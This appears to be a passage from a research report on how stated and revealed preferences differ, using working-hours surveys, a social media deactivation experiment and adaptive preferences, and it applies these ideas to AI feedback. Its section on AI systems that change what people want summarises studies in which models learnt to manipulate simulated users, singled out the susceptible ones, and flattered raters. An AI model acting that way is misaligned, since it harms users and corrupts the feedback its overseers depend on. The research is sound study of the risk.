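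In a rat race, an associate's willingness to trade pay for shorter hours depends on whether her colleagues' hours fall too. One could ask her whether she would give up a tenth of her pay for a tenth fewer hours if the other associates carried on as before, and then whether she would accept the same terms if they applied to every associate. If she refuses the first offer but accepts the second, she wants shorter hours but is afraid of falling behind, whereas if she refuses both, she probably wants the money.

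A survey question can easily blur the two. In an online survey reported in ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2 per cent of 2,377 associates said they would earn less in exchange for a lower billable-hour requirement. The most popular cut was 20 per cent, chosen by 31.9 per cent. But a requirement usually applies to a whole firm, so some respondents may have pictured a new rule for everybody and others a private arrangement. The magazine called the survey unscientific, and overworked associates had the most reason to fill it in.

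The question in the German panel has the same ambiguity, because it doesn't mention colleagues or promotion. In the prisoner's dilemma above, someone who took her colleague's long hours as given and thought about the bonus would answer "long", so she would have an hours gap of zero while still being in the trap. Someone who forgot about the bonus would answer "short". So we can't tell for certain from the hours gap whether there is a rat race.

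Jarosch and colleagues deliberately take no position on what causes the gaps. Their estimate of what a 37-hour limit is worth to workers depends only on each person's own hours and pay. If Germans work long hours partly to keep up with each other, a limit for everyone would be worth more than this estimate, because it would also remove the harm in the second bracket.

### Rivalry between firms and between neighbours

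Races can also extend beyond one workplace. Kovvali and Masur describe firms that promise clients round-the-clock service. If one firm lets its staff rest, it will lose clients to a competitor that doesn't. A firm may therefore be unable to shorten hours even if all its employees and managers want to.

Their third example is housing. Some workers work extra hours to bid more for a limited number of desirable flats, and others have to do the same to keep up. If two people compete for one flat and each earns an extra €200 a month to spend on it, the rent rises by about €200, and the flat may well go to the person who would have got it anyway. The extra work has then raised the landlord's income and left both bidders with less free time.

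A worker who changes employers also changes colleagues, so she is choosing between two shared arrangements, at least within the workplace. Lachowska and colleagues found that, at a given hourly wage, prime-age workers in Washington State tend to favour employers with longer hours. If typical workplaces there were prisoner's-dilemma rat races, workers should have moved towards employers where everyone works less.

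This is an inference from their results, and it has limits. Employers with long hours may offer a better chance of promotion, which would attract people who want to compete for it. Job moves also cannot reveal the cost of competition for housing, because a worker who changes employers in the same city still faces the same rents. Salaried lawyers are also among the workers whose hours those records measure least accurately. Still, the inference is a reason to doubt that a rat race explains the hours of most American workers.

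### Norms that people may endorse

Colleagues' hours can matter even when no prize is at stake. Kovvali and Masur argue that American culture has long treated hard work as part of being a good citizen, and that politicians of all parties reinforce this message. It is hard to say how much such ideals add to the working week. Antal concluded from his review that social norms and preference formation are poorly understood.

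People follow some norms to avoid disapproval, and others because the norms have become part of how they see themselves, so they follow them even when nobody is watching. Suppose two doctors regularly stay an hour late because everyone on the ward does. One would be ashamed to leave her patients earlier, while the other would happily go home but dreads what her colleagues would think. Because their records are identical, an analyst who tried to subtract "social influence" from their hours would take an hour off both. That would be wrong for the first doctor, who endorses the custom.

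The objection is serious. People learn most of their values from others, so a method that discarded every want with a social origin would have little left. Kovvali and Masur accept that many Americans may want long hours for cultural reasons that are no cause for concern, but they object to a labour market that leaves the rest with no alternative.

Asking people whether they would keep the arrangement for everyone is better than trying to subtract the norm's influence from their choices. If the two doctors could end the custom for the entire ward, the first would keep it and the second would end it. The analyst doesn't have to decide which influences on them are legitimate. But someone who fears her colleagues' disapproval may also give the interviewer the answer they would approve of.

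Partners at home present a similar problem. Suppose the invented worker would choose 33 hours on her own but stays at 40 because her husband worries about the mortgage. His worry may be a pressure on her or one of the things she cares about, and is probably some of both. In the German data of Jarosch and colleagues, married workers want to cut their hours by more than unmarried workers do. That could reflect what their partners want, but it could equally reflect the amount of housework.

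### Paying to leave and paying for everyone to leave

The closest test of the difference between individual and collective preferences comes from a social media experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked the students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. They first published the experiment in full in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) and also describe it in *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

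To make people answer honestly, the researchers said they would later draw a sum at random and offer it to people for deactivating the account, but only to those whose earlier answers implied that they would accept. A student who would really need $55 does best to say so. If she claims to need $80 and the draw is $60, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she claims to need $30 and the draw is $40, she gets an offer that is too low.

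The question had three versions. In the first, other students carried on as usual. In the second, the researchers would also ask the other participants at the university to deactivate their accounts. Some presumably would, but each student still named a price only for her own account. In the third, all participants at the university would deactivate together.

| Four weeks without the platform | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
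|---|---|---|
| She leaves, others carry on | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| She leaves, and some others leave too | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| All participants leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row is equivalent to a worker's choice of hours, and about 90 per cent of users put a positive value on their account. From this information alone, an economist would conclude that both platforms make their users better off, but the third row reverses that conclusion for the average user. The difference between the two rows roughly estimates the second bracket in the earlier equation. For the average TikTok user, being off the platform while others stay on is about $79 worse than being off it along with them (55 + 24). For Instagram the figure is about $53.

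The question in the second row mentions other people's behaviour, but respondents still choose only for themselves, and about 70 per cent of users value their accounts even then. To find out which common arrangement people want, designers of such questions have to let respondents choose for the group.

People who didn't use the platforms were even keener to be rid of them. Among non-users, 83 per cent would pay something for a campus without TikTok and 56 per cent for one without Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues explain this with a fear of missing out that grows with the number of users. Once enough people have joined, a reluctant person is better off joining too, although she would have been happier if the platform had never existed. The first people to join a platform mostly like it, and the share of reluctant users grows as it spreads. Among users who wished for a joint deactivation,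 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram gave the fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

The students don't seem to have simply wanted help with a bad habit, though some did mention addiction. Leaving while others stayed would have given them that help too, but they wanted $55 to do it. Students also don't wish every popular app away, since only 5 per cent would prefer a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison.

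Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that a student pays for a joint deactivation because she thinks TikTok is bad for other people. The $24 would then include her opinion of what is good for them as well as her own interest. The fear of missing out suggests that self-interest is a large part of her motive, but the prices alone don't show how much each contributes.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because two ways of measuring it disagree. By the prices, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would be better off if everyone left. But when Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly who would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would. TikTok is the worse trap by the first measure and Instagram by the second. The researchers note that the two measures are highly correlated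 from person to person, which is reassuring about who dislikes the platforms most, but it doesn't tell us how many users are trapped. (The questions also differ, since four weeks without an app on one campus is a much smaller change than a world without it.)

All the participants were students aged 18 or over, and being left out may matter unusually much to students. The experiment is good evidence that individual and collective valuations can have opposite signs when real money is at stake, but the exact dollar figures shouldn't be applied to older users or other products.

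### What this could mean for AI

None of these experiments involved AI models, so extending them to AI is conjecture. Their logic applies most directly where users compete with each other.

An assistant that helps people write job applications could produce a plain letter or one that embellishes every achievement. If employers compare letters side by side, the embellished one helps an applicant whatever the others send. Once everyone sends one, employers discount them all, so applicants gain nothing and have to defend their exaggerations at the interview. With the payoffs from the table of the two workers, about 73 per cent of applicants will choose the embellished letter, though all would prefer that nobody sent one.

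A developer who trains on those choices will get a model that embellishes for everyone who uses it, so the developer's decision is collective, like a rule about hours for a whole firm. The developer needs to know the value of embellishment when all the letters change together, but the data measure its value to one applicant while the others' letters stay the same.

Pairwise comparisons by hired raters don't avoid the problem. A rater may be more troubled by exaggeration than the applicant, because she isn't applying for the job. But if she has to say which letter serves this user better, she too judges as if the other applicants' letters stay the same. Randomly varying which answers each user sees, the remedy for limited options, doesn't help either, because it changes one person's letter at a time.

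Adoption figures are ambiguous for the same reason. If students use an assistant because their classmates do and the teacher grades them against each other, its use could grow rapidly whether most of them are delighted with it or wish it didn't exist. The reasoning of Bursztyn and colleagues implies that early adopters are more likely than late ones to like an assistant for its own sake, so a developer might learn something by studying the two groups separately. But some late adopters may simply have been slow to hear of it.

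Much of what people do with AI has little effect on anyone else. Someone who translates a recipe or asks why her tomatoes are dying isn't competing with anyone, so the second bracket is close to zero and her own choice is a reasonable guide. The bracket can also be positive. If a colleague's assistant catches errors that she would otherwise have to deal with, she benefits from his using it, and individual choices understate what the shared arrangement is worth. Because the direction of the error depends on the use, it would make no sense to apply a single correction to all AI feedback.

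Researchers could adapt the three questions put to the students fairly directly to AI assistants. They could ask students on a course how much they would need to be paid to go without an assistant for four weeks while the others kept theirs, how much they would need if many of the others gave theirs up too, and how much they would pay or accept for the whole course to go without. A large difference between the first and third answers would suggest a trap. For a collective question about an assistant's behaviour rather than its use, researchers might ask the applicant whether she would want it to embellish letters for every candidate, including her rivals.

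Such questions have to specify who "everyone" is. A class that gives up AI may still have to compete with graduates of other universities, so its members might support a nationwide ban but reject one for their own course. Developers are in a similar position to the firms that promise round-the-clock service. If one developer trains its assistant to write only plain letters, applicants can switch to a rival's assistant without that restriction, and many would have good reason to.

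An average can also differ from what most people want. Instagram users would pay $6 on average for a joint deactivation, but more than half wouldn't pay anything. If a collective question about AI gave a similar result, a developer who followed the average would remove something that most users were content to keep.

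## When wants adjust to what people have

So far, this report has assumed that what a person wants stays the same, even when employers, questionnaires or colleagues hide it. Over several years it may change, and the hours she already works can be one cause.

### Two ways to close a gap

Suppose a woman works 40 hours a week and wants to work 35, so her hours gap is −5. Some years later the gap is zero. Her employer may have cut her week to 35 hours, or she may still work 40 and now want 40. Anyone who looks only at the gap will record the same success in both cases.

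A simple rule shows how the want could rise. Each year, let 30 per cent of the remaining gap pass into it:

desired hours next year = desired hours + 0.3 × (actual hours − desired hours).

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual hours | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Desired hours | 35 | 36.5 | 37.6 | 38.3 |
| Hours gap | −5 | −3.5 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

After three years the gap has shrunk from five hours to 1.7, although nothing about her working life has changed. By the approximation used earlier, the harm it does her has fallen by almost nine-tenths. An employer who did nothing in that time would appear to have solved most of the problem. If he then gave her the 35-hour week she originally wanted, she would count as underemployed by 3.3 hours.

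The 30 per cent rate is an illustration and is probably too high. At that rate, a gap of five hours would shrink to less than ten minutes within ten years. Yet the average gap among German full-timers has barely changed since 1985. Either wants adjust much more slowly, or new gaps open about as fast as old ones close.

### Following the same people

Researchers need a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, to see whether the gap changes because actual hours move or because desired hours do. Reynolds and Aletraris (2006), in *Pursuing Preferences*, used the first two years of a large Australian panel survey. Among workers whose actual and desired hours differed in the first year, 36 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women had no mismatch in the second. Knaus and Otterbach (2016), in *Work Hour Mismatch and Job Mobility*, report that changes in desired hours contributed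 more to resolving these mismatches than changes in actual hours.

Later years of the Australian survey show a similar pattern. Between 2009 and 2010, the mismatch ended for 782 workers. For about 45 per cent of them, the main change was in the hours they wanted, and for about a third it was in the hours they worked. For the remaining fifth or so, the two changed by similar amounts.

Knaus and Otterbach did the same kind of analysis with 18,264 employees from Germany's Socio-Economic Panel between 1997 and 2012. They counted people as over- or underemployed if their gap was more than 2.5 hours. They compared people who changed jobs with people who stayed but had been similar beforehand in hours, pay, age and many other respects. The table gives the average change over one year.

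| Workers | Gap at the start | Stayed: actual hours | Stayed: desired hours | Changed job: actual hours | Changed job: desired hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overemployed men | −10.3 | −1.4 | +1.2 | −2.8 | +1.1 |
| Overemployed women | −9.6 | −1.4 | +1.4 | −3.6 | +1.4 |
| Underemployed men | +11.1 | +4.3 | −3.6 | +8.5 | −2.6 |
| Underemployed women | +11.5 | +2.6 | −2.6 | +9.1 | −0.6 |

Among people who stayed in their jobs, desired hours changed nearly as much as actual hours did. But those who were overemployed raised their desired hours by only 11 to 14 per cent of the gap between hours worked and hours wanted, less than half the rate in the example. Most of them were still overemployed a year later.

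Underemployed people gave up more of what they wanted, especially if they kept the same job. Underemployed women who kept their jobs lowered their desired hours by 2.6 hours, while those who found a new job, usually with much longer hours, lowered theirs by only 0.6. This is what we would expect if people adjust their wants when they can't adjust their hours, but overemployed people showed no such difference between those who kept their jobs and those who changed them.

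The Danish evidence covers a longer period. *Do Preferences Impact Behavior and Wellbeing?* (Bonke and Schultz-Nielsen, 2014) followed 763 employed people from 2001 to 2008/09. Of those dissatisfied with their hours in 2001, 62 per cent were content by the end. People who had wanted a shorter week in 2001 were working two hours more on average by 2008/09, yet about 60 per cent of them were now content.

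Bonke and Schultz-Nielsen write that the people in this group who became content cut their week by a little over four hours. That figure is a regression estimate relative to people who were content in both years, whose own week grew by 3.6 hours, so the actual cut was only about half an hour. In 2001, Danes who wanted a shorter week wanted to work about eight hours less on average, so most of the gap must have closed because wants changed.

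This doesn't yet show that people adapted to their jobs. Nearly a third of those who were content in 2001 had become dissatisfied seven years later, and wants can change for other reasons. People who had a child between the surveys, for example, were less likely than others to want more hours at the end of the period. Bonke and Schultz-Nielsen suggest that adaptive preferences may explain why people whose hours had risen were less likely to want a shorter week. But some of them may have taken on longer hours because they had already come to want them.

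The same doubt applies to the finding in Antal's review that current working hours are among the best-known influences on the hours people want. People could come to want the hours they work, or they could choose jobs whose hours they already like.

### Answers that drift back

Some of the apparent change in wants in these surveys may only reflect people's moods when they answered. Suppose some men always want to work five fewer hours, but say "ten" in a bad week and "none" in a good one. If researchers pick out the men who said ten, a year later those men will say five on average. Their wants will seem to have moved halfway towards their actual hours, though they wanted five fewer hours both times.

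This could also explain why the underemployed Germans seemed to adapt more. Across the combined groups in Knaus and Otterbach's data, the average man wanted to work about 4.3 hours less than he did. Men who wanted ten hours less were therefore about six hours from the average, while men who wanted 11 hours more were over 15 hours from it. If answers are partly temporary, both groups should drift back towards the average, and the second should drift further. Among men who stayed in their jobs, the first group moved 43 per cent of the way back to the average and the second moved 51 per cent. For women, the figures were 40 and 37 per cent. Most of the difference between overemployed and underemployed workers therefore disappears after allowing for how far their initial answers were from the average.

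Another sign of drift is that the average gap in all four groups had widened in the year before the researchers selected people, as it would if many of those people were at a temporary peak. The peak may have been real, caused by a hectic year at work, for example, but coming down from it still wouldn't be adaptation.

Changes in hours that workers did not choose make a better test. Knaus and Otterbach describe a 2012 study by Loog, Dohmen and Vendrik of German civil servants and other public employees whose standard working week had changed. The hours they wanted fell quickly when the week got shorter but barely changed when it got longer. If this holds more widely, people get used to gaining free time more easily than to losing it, and the woman in the example would still want close to 35 hours after three years.

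Nearly two decades of British data also count against steady adaptation. If people simply got used to their hours, the gap between the hours they work and the hours they want would shrink and not return. *Riding the Waves of Work and Life* (Reynolds and McKinzie, 2018) grouped people by the whole sequence of their yearly answers. Nearly everyone had a mismatch at some point, usually overemployment, and most people moved in and out of mismatch over the years.

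Reynolds and McKinzie attribute the waves to unstable schedules in some jobs and, in others, to fixed hours that can't adjust to a worker's changing needs. Some of the switching could again be noise. Someone whose feelings never change, but who has a 60 per cent chance of answering "fewer hours" each year, would switch her answer about four times over ten yearly interviews.

### Sour grapes

An adaptive preference is a want that has moved toward what a person has or thinks possible. The philosopher Jon Elster made the idea famous in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox's want changes without his choosing or noticing it, which spares him frustration. Elster distinguished such cases from deliberately accepting one's limits and from learning what one likes by trying it.

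Interviews by Campbell and van Wanrooy (2013) suggest that something similar happens with long hours. According to Holst and Bringmann, some interviewees would have liked a shorter week but described their hours as a free choice. Campbell and van Wanrooy's explanation is that these workers failed to recognise indirect pressure. Others found it hard to judge their hours separately from the rest of the job, such as interesting work or good career prospects.

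Overruling people on this point is risky. A worker who says she chose her long hours may have overlooked the pressure on her, or she may have noticed it and decided the job was worth it. The interviews show that "the hours I want" can mean several things, but they can't show how common each meaning is.

Later philosophers have objected to treating every adapted want as suspect. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that a want should be judged by whether the person endorses it on reflection, however she came to have it. Serene Khader, writing in 2011 about women in poor countries, pointed out that people often choose sensibly among bad options without losing their ability to judge them. In her view, an adapted want is concerning when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her, and she would probably revise it in better ones.

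By that standard, a woman who has got used to working 40 hours a week instead of 35 probably doesn't need rescuing. It would be different if she had got used to 70 hours and her health was failing. The invented worker from the earlier examples is a harder case. She might be happiest at 25 hours but no longer sees that as a real option. Her current hours do her no obvious harm, but she may be missing something she would value a lot.

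### Telling the explanations apart

A rise in the hours she wants, from 35 to 40, therefore has at least four possible explanations. She may have resigned herself to her hours, learnt that she likes them, had a change in her circumstances, or just given an unusual answer. The table shows the different predictions these explanations make. The predictions are inferences, and none of the studies above tested all four.

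| Why the answer rose to 40 | If someone asks again a month later | If she is offered 35 hours in the same job, with no harm to her career |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | Still 40 | She takes it, or wants it again once she believes the offer |
| Learning | Still 40 | She declines, even after trying it |
| Changed circumstances | Still 40 | She declines for now, but may accept when her circumstances change again |
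| Noise | Closer to her usual answer | She decides according to her usual want |

Asking people the same question twice within a month would cheaply identify much of the noise in their answers. A third yearly interview would help separate noise from adaptation, because an answer that is extreme due to noise moves back only once, while adaptation continues from year to year. Records of births, divorces and debts would show many changes in circumstances.

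Separating resignation from learning takes more effort, because both leave a steady answer of 40. Elster's distinction suggests letting people try the alternative. An employer could offer a 35-hour week to a random half of the staff who say that they are content with 40, let them try it for six months, and then ask both halves again. If many of those who tried it wanted to keep it, their earlier contentment was partly resignation. Even then, some of them may have discovered a taste for free time that they never had before. Answers from before they got used to 40 hours would help to settle this, which is a reason to survey people when they start a job. (Whether desired hours predict the hours people later work is a separate matter.)

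### AI systems that change what people want

A job may change a worker's wants without anyone intending it. An AI system can learn to change what its users want if its training rewards it for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of an AI that acts over time to cover this. In the standard model, an action a takes the world from state s to state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The paper adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the AI's action can change θ as well as s. The same action can then earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to score it.

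In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates being shown them at +100. Doing nothing counts as 0, and the AI acts three times.

| Whose wants do the scoring | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
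| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because one bad moment can lead to any number of good ones. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that train on clicks over a long period have roughly this objective. They liken ordinary training on human feedback to the last row, because raters judge a response after they have read it. A model can then score well by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information.

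The similarity to the last row is weaker than it sounds. When a rater compares two answers and moves on, the model has little chance to change what she wants, though it may influence which answer she picks. The incentive to change people's wants should be stronger when developers train on long conversations or on whether users come back.

Scoring everything by the wants people had at the start works for Bob only because he starts out as someone we would trust. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would have the AI keep him one, and even pull him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining on fresh feedback may not help, because Bob would keep asking for more conspiracy theories.

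Making the AI short-sighted doesn't reliably help either. If it plans only one or two steps ahead, it gains nothing by converting Bob. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it where a far-sighted one might not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some influence that people may not want or makes the AI extremely cautious. One of their own proposals allows an action plan only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no AI. In Bob's case, that allows only inaction.

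We also can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. The table could stay the same if the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a boy hates at first and later loves. The woman who came to want 40 hours presents the same problem, because resignation and learning can produce identical figures.

These examples prove that such incentives can exist, but not that today's assistants act on them. Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran a more realistic test by training language models on feedback from simulated users. Some of the models learnt to manipulate users, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, models learnt to pick them out and treat the rest normally. The simulated users had no wants of their own, though, so the experiment could not show a model changing them.

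Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that people who wrote about social media with the help of an AI that favoured one side shifted towards that side, both in their text and in a survey afterwards. The experiment measured opinions straight after a single task, not lasting changes in what people want from an assistant. To detect lasting changes, researchers would have to give some people access to the assistant at random and question everyone again months later. Returning to the same raters, as one group of researchers did after two years, can show that their wants have changed, but attributing the change to AI requires a comparison group.

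### Why satisfaction can rise when service does not

Suppose an assistant's average user rating rises from 6 out of 10 one year to 7 the next. This could happen even if the developer hadn't improved the assistant, just as the woman with the 40-hour week became more content while her job stayed the same. For example, if people stop expecting an assistant to check its facts, they will complain less about its errors.

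The average can rise even if nobody changes their mind. Say half the users give the assistant 8 and half give it 4, for an average of 6. If half of the unhappy ones leave, the average among those who remain is 6.7. (The panel studies of hours have a similar weakness, since they leave out people who gave up work because they couldn't get the hours they wanted.)

A developer who has kept last year's version can find out more, by having a random group of this year's users try it without knowing which version they have. Then

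total rise = (new version now − old version now) + (old version now − old version last year).

If the old version now scores 6.8, only 0.2 of the one-point rise comes from changes to the assistant. The other 0.8 comes from changes in the users. Either different people now use the assistant, or the same people judge it differently. Following the same individuals over time would separate these two causes.

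The same people may rate the old version higher than they did a year ago because they have learnt to ask better questions and so get better help from it. To check this, the developer could show people who have never used the assistant a sample of last year's and this year's conversations and ask which users got better help. If the newcomers see no difference, lower expectations become a more likely explanation. But newcomers may also miss what experienced users have learnt to value, so their verdict shouldn't automatically outweigh that of daily users.

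## Which measure to trust, and by what standard

If newcomers and daily users disagree about which version of an assistant is better, its developer has to decide what would make one of them right. The invented worker poses the same problem. She works 40 hours a week and says she wants 33, and someone who calls one of these figures her real preference could mean any of three things:

- It predicts what she will choose later.
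- Her life goes better if somebody acts on it.
- She endorses it when she thinks it over with the facts in front of her.

The standards are prediction, welfare and endorsement. They often agree, which may be why people rarely say which one they mean. But they can disagree, as they do for smokers. Someone who smoked last week will probably smoke next week, yet around 2000 about 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit.

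### When choices and interests part

The smoking figure comes from *How are Preferences Revealed?* by Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), who think economists too readily treat people's choices as a record of their interests. They list five signs that a choice may not show what is good for the chooser: she accepted a default, the decision was complicated, she had little experience with it, someone was marketing one of the options to her, and the costs and benefits came at different times.

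Defaults provide the clearest evidence. At four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan, 25 to 43 per cent of employees had joined six months after being hired when they had to sign up. When the company enrolled everyone who didn't object, 86 to 96 per cent were in the plan. Changing the enrolment rule can't have increased employees' need for a pension by that much. Someone predicting who would join should therefore start with the default, but would learn almost nothing from it about how much anyone ought to save.

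Beshears and colleagues write about saving and investing, but at least three of their warning signs seem to apply to the invented worker. She accepted the 40 hours that came with the job, has never tried working 33, and would face the awkwardness of asking for a change before she got the benefit.

Their example of delayed benefits shows how much that last point can matter. Suppose that asking her boss would cause her 4 units of discomfort on the day and bring 6 units of benefit a month later, and that she gives anything in the future half the weight of the present. Planning ahead, she values the request at ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1, so she resolves to ask next month. When the day comes, the discomfort counts in full, so the value falls to ½ × 6 − 4 = −1 and she puts it off. This can repeat every month, so she can sincerely want 33 hours for years without ever asking.

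Real savers behave much like this. In a survey at one company, two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. Beshears and colleagues argue that a good model should explain what people say as well as what they do, though many economists would dismiss the plans as empty talk. They add that it would be odd to work out someone's interests without considering her own view of them.

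They don't take that view at face value either. They suggest combining it with other evidence, each kind of which has a weakness:

- Employers can make people choose without a default. At one firm that did this, enrolment fell between the two default systems, somewhat closer to automatic enrolment. But a person can still choose badly.
- Analysts can give more weight to experienced people. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, presumably because they haven't yet learnt to avoid them. Few people get comparable practice at choosing a working week.
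- Averages cancel out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people share, such as investing too much in their own employer's shares.
- Experts and well-trained choosers deserve extra weight if they have nothing to sell. A little training is not enough, since short courses on investing barely change what people do.
- Economists can estimate a model that includes people's mistakes, then decide which parts of it count as interests. The data cannot make that decision for them.

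When these measures agree, Beshears and colleagues would let a government advise people or set a default that is easy to opt out of. They would not want it to intervene when the measures conflict. That is sensible advice for a government, but an employer still has to set some working week, and a developer still has to train its model on something.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

All this assumes that people have a true preference, which better conditions would bring out. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have one. They discuss a 1990 experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Other students, who were given the mug and could sell it back, typically wanted $7.12 for it. Both groups would go home with either a mug or money,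 so the difference looks irrational, but it is unclear which price is the mistake.

Some economists answer such questions by asking what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues apply this test to a hypothetical man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front. With all these powers, Joe would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. He would still have to weigh pleasure against health, and it may be that no calculation settles how. If none does, he can keep taking whatever is at the front without making an error in reasoning.

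They think that insisting this improved Joe must have a fixed preference means imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they know of no psychological theory that supports this picture. They do accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, because those options can be ranked objectively by price.

The German parents fit this argument well, since more than three times as many of them wanted fewer hours when the survey left out the filter question. A parent who would answer "keep" on one form and "33 hours" on the other may have no true answer for researchers to uncover.

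Philosophers and economists still disagree about this. *The econ within or the econ above*, a defence of purified preferences, tries to do without the inner agent by relying on structural rationality, roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on how well she reasons. That may answer the psychological objection, but it wouldn't tell us what the mug is worth, since someone could consistently value it at either price. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and contrasts two principles that economists use to infer interests from choices: that a person's interests don't depend on irrelevant context, and that she is sovereign over her own choices. These principles conflict if her choices change with irrelevant context.

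Even if Infante and colleagues are right, choices remain informative. At a price of $2 the typical student prefers the mug under either procedure, and at $10 the typical student prefers the money. The answer depends on the procedure only between $3.12 and $7.12. Hours may be similar. About half of the wishes for the largest cuts passed the German filter, and almost none of the wishes for the smallest cuts did, so an economist can be more confident about a worker who wants to drop 15 hours than about one who wants to drop two.

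### Preferences as evidence or as the goal

AI researchers rarely commit to a standard. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on the subject and found that most don't define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for a general assistant. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, often under the influence of others, and revise them over time. Some options may also be impossible to rank. One possible fix is the endorsement standard, which aims at what a person would want if she knew more or thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this standard for someone who changes her mind because she learns a fact, but they don't think it helps when her values shift. A woman who has come to want 40 hours of work instead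 of 35 may be neither better nor worse informed than before.

They propose that developers aim for the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain of what a person wants, and it helps her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It puts her values ahead of a passing request, and it won't harm other people on her behalf. They see no problem with ordinary reward models for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are used to weighing cost against quality.

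In their view, raters already supply evidence about a standard. A rater who marks one response as more truthful is judging it by a criterion, and may not be saying what she would enjoy reading. Many pairwise comparisons may therefore not be personal preferences, which would help explain why researchers have had such trouble classifying them as either stated or revealed preference.

One obvious objection is that developers will have to ask people what a good assistant is, and that wording, limited options and social pressure will distort those answers just as they distort answers about hours. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to settle the standard collectively. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI researchers, Sophie Bridgers argues that the standard can depart only so far from human judgment, because an action that nobody would endorse even in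 the best conditions is not in line with human values. She adds that the human input could include more than introspection and preference judgments.

Another reply is that comparisons can improve a system before people agree on an ideal. Two raters with different ideas of a good assistant can both reject an answer that contains an invented reference.

These replies narrow the disagreement. Both sides now use people's choices and self-reports as evidence, but they still disagree about what the evidence is for. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, so it is unclear which should have authority. The invented worker may want help with a report at nine in the evening, a 33-hour week, and a life in which work matters less. An assistant that helps her write the report serves the first want and possibly neither of the others.

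### Do desired hours predict later hours?

Prediction is the easiest standard to test, but "predicts" can mean two things. One is being the best single forecast of the hours a person will work, and desired hours clearly aren't that, at least over a year. In Knaus and Otterbach's data, overemployed German men who kept their jobs wanted to work 10.3 fewer hours a week on average but cut only 1.4. Forecasting no change would therefore have overestimated their average week by 1.4 hours, while forecasting the hours they wanted would have underestimated it by 8.9.

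The other meaning is that desired hours improve a forecast that already uses current hours. Euwals, Melenberg and van Soest (1998), in *Testing the predictive value of subjective labour supply data*, used a Dutch panel to test whether the difference between desired and actual hours helps to predict how a person's actual hours will change. For women it did, while for men the results were mixed. The study used both conventional tests and more flexible ones that assume less about the shape of the relationship, so the result for women doesn't depend on assuming one particular shape.

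The Danish panel allows a longer test. Bonke and Schultz-Nielsen report the following averages for 763 people.

| Wish in 2001 | Hours in 2001 | Hours in 2008/09 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hours | 30.4 | 38.9 | +8.5 |
| Same hours | 35.7 | 39.3 | +3.6 |
| Fewer hours | 36.2 | 38.1 | +2.0 |

People who wanted fewer hours ended up working more, so their wish seems to have predicted nothing. But hours rose in every group, and theirs rose least. After adjusting for age and sex, their change was 2.2 hours below that of people who had been content, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.6 hours below to 0.2 above. People who wanted more hours gained 4.6 hours relative to the content group. (The publisher's summary of Bonke and Schultz-Nielsen states that most overworked people managed to adjust their hours to the desired level, which is hard to reconcile with this table.)

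The larger effect, among people who wanted more hours, is less convincing because they started from a much lower level and all three groups ended at 38 or 39 hours. Some of them may have been working short hours only temporarily, and their hours would have risen whatever they wanted. People who wanted fewer hours started close to those content with their hours, so that comparison is fairer, but its result is small and uncertain. Wishes, age and sex together account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how hours changed.

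British data from the 1990s, which Bonke and Schultz-Nielsen also describe, suggest a similarly modest link. From one year to the next, nearly 40 per cent of full-time workers who wanted a change in hours moved in the direction they wanted, and more than 25 per cent moved in the opposite direction. So among those whose hours changed, roughly three in five got the change they wanted, compared with the one in two expected by chance.

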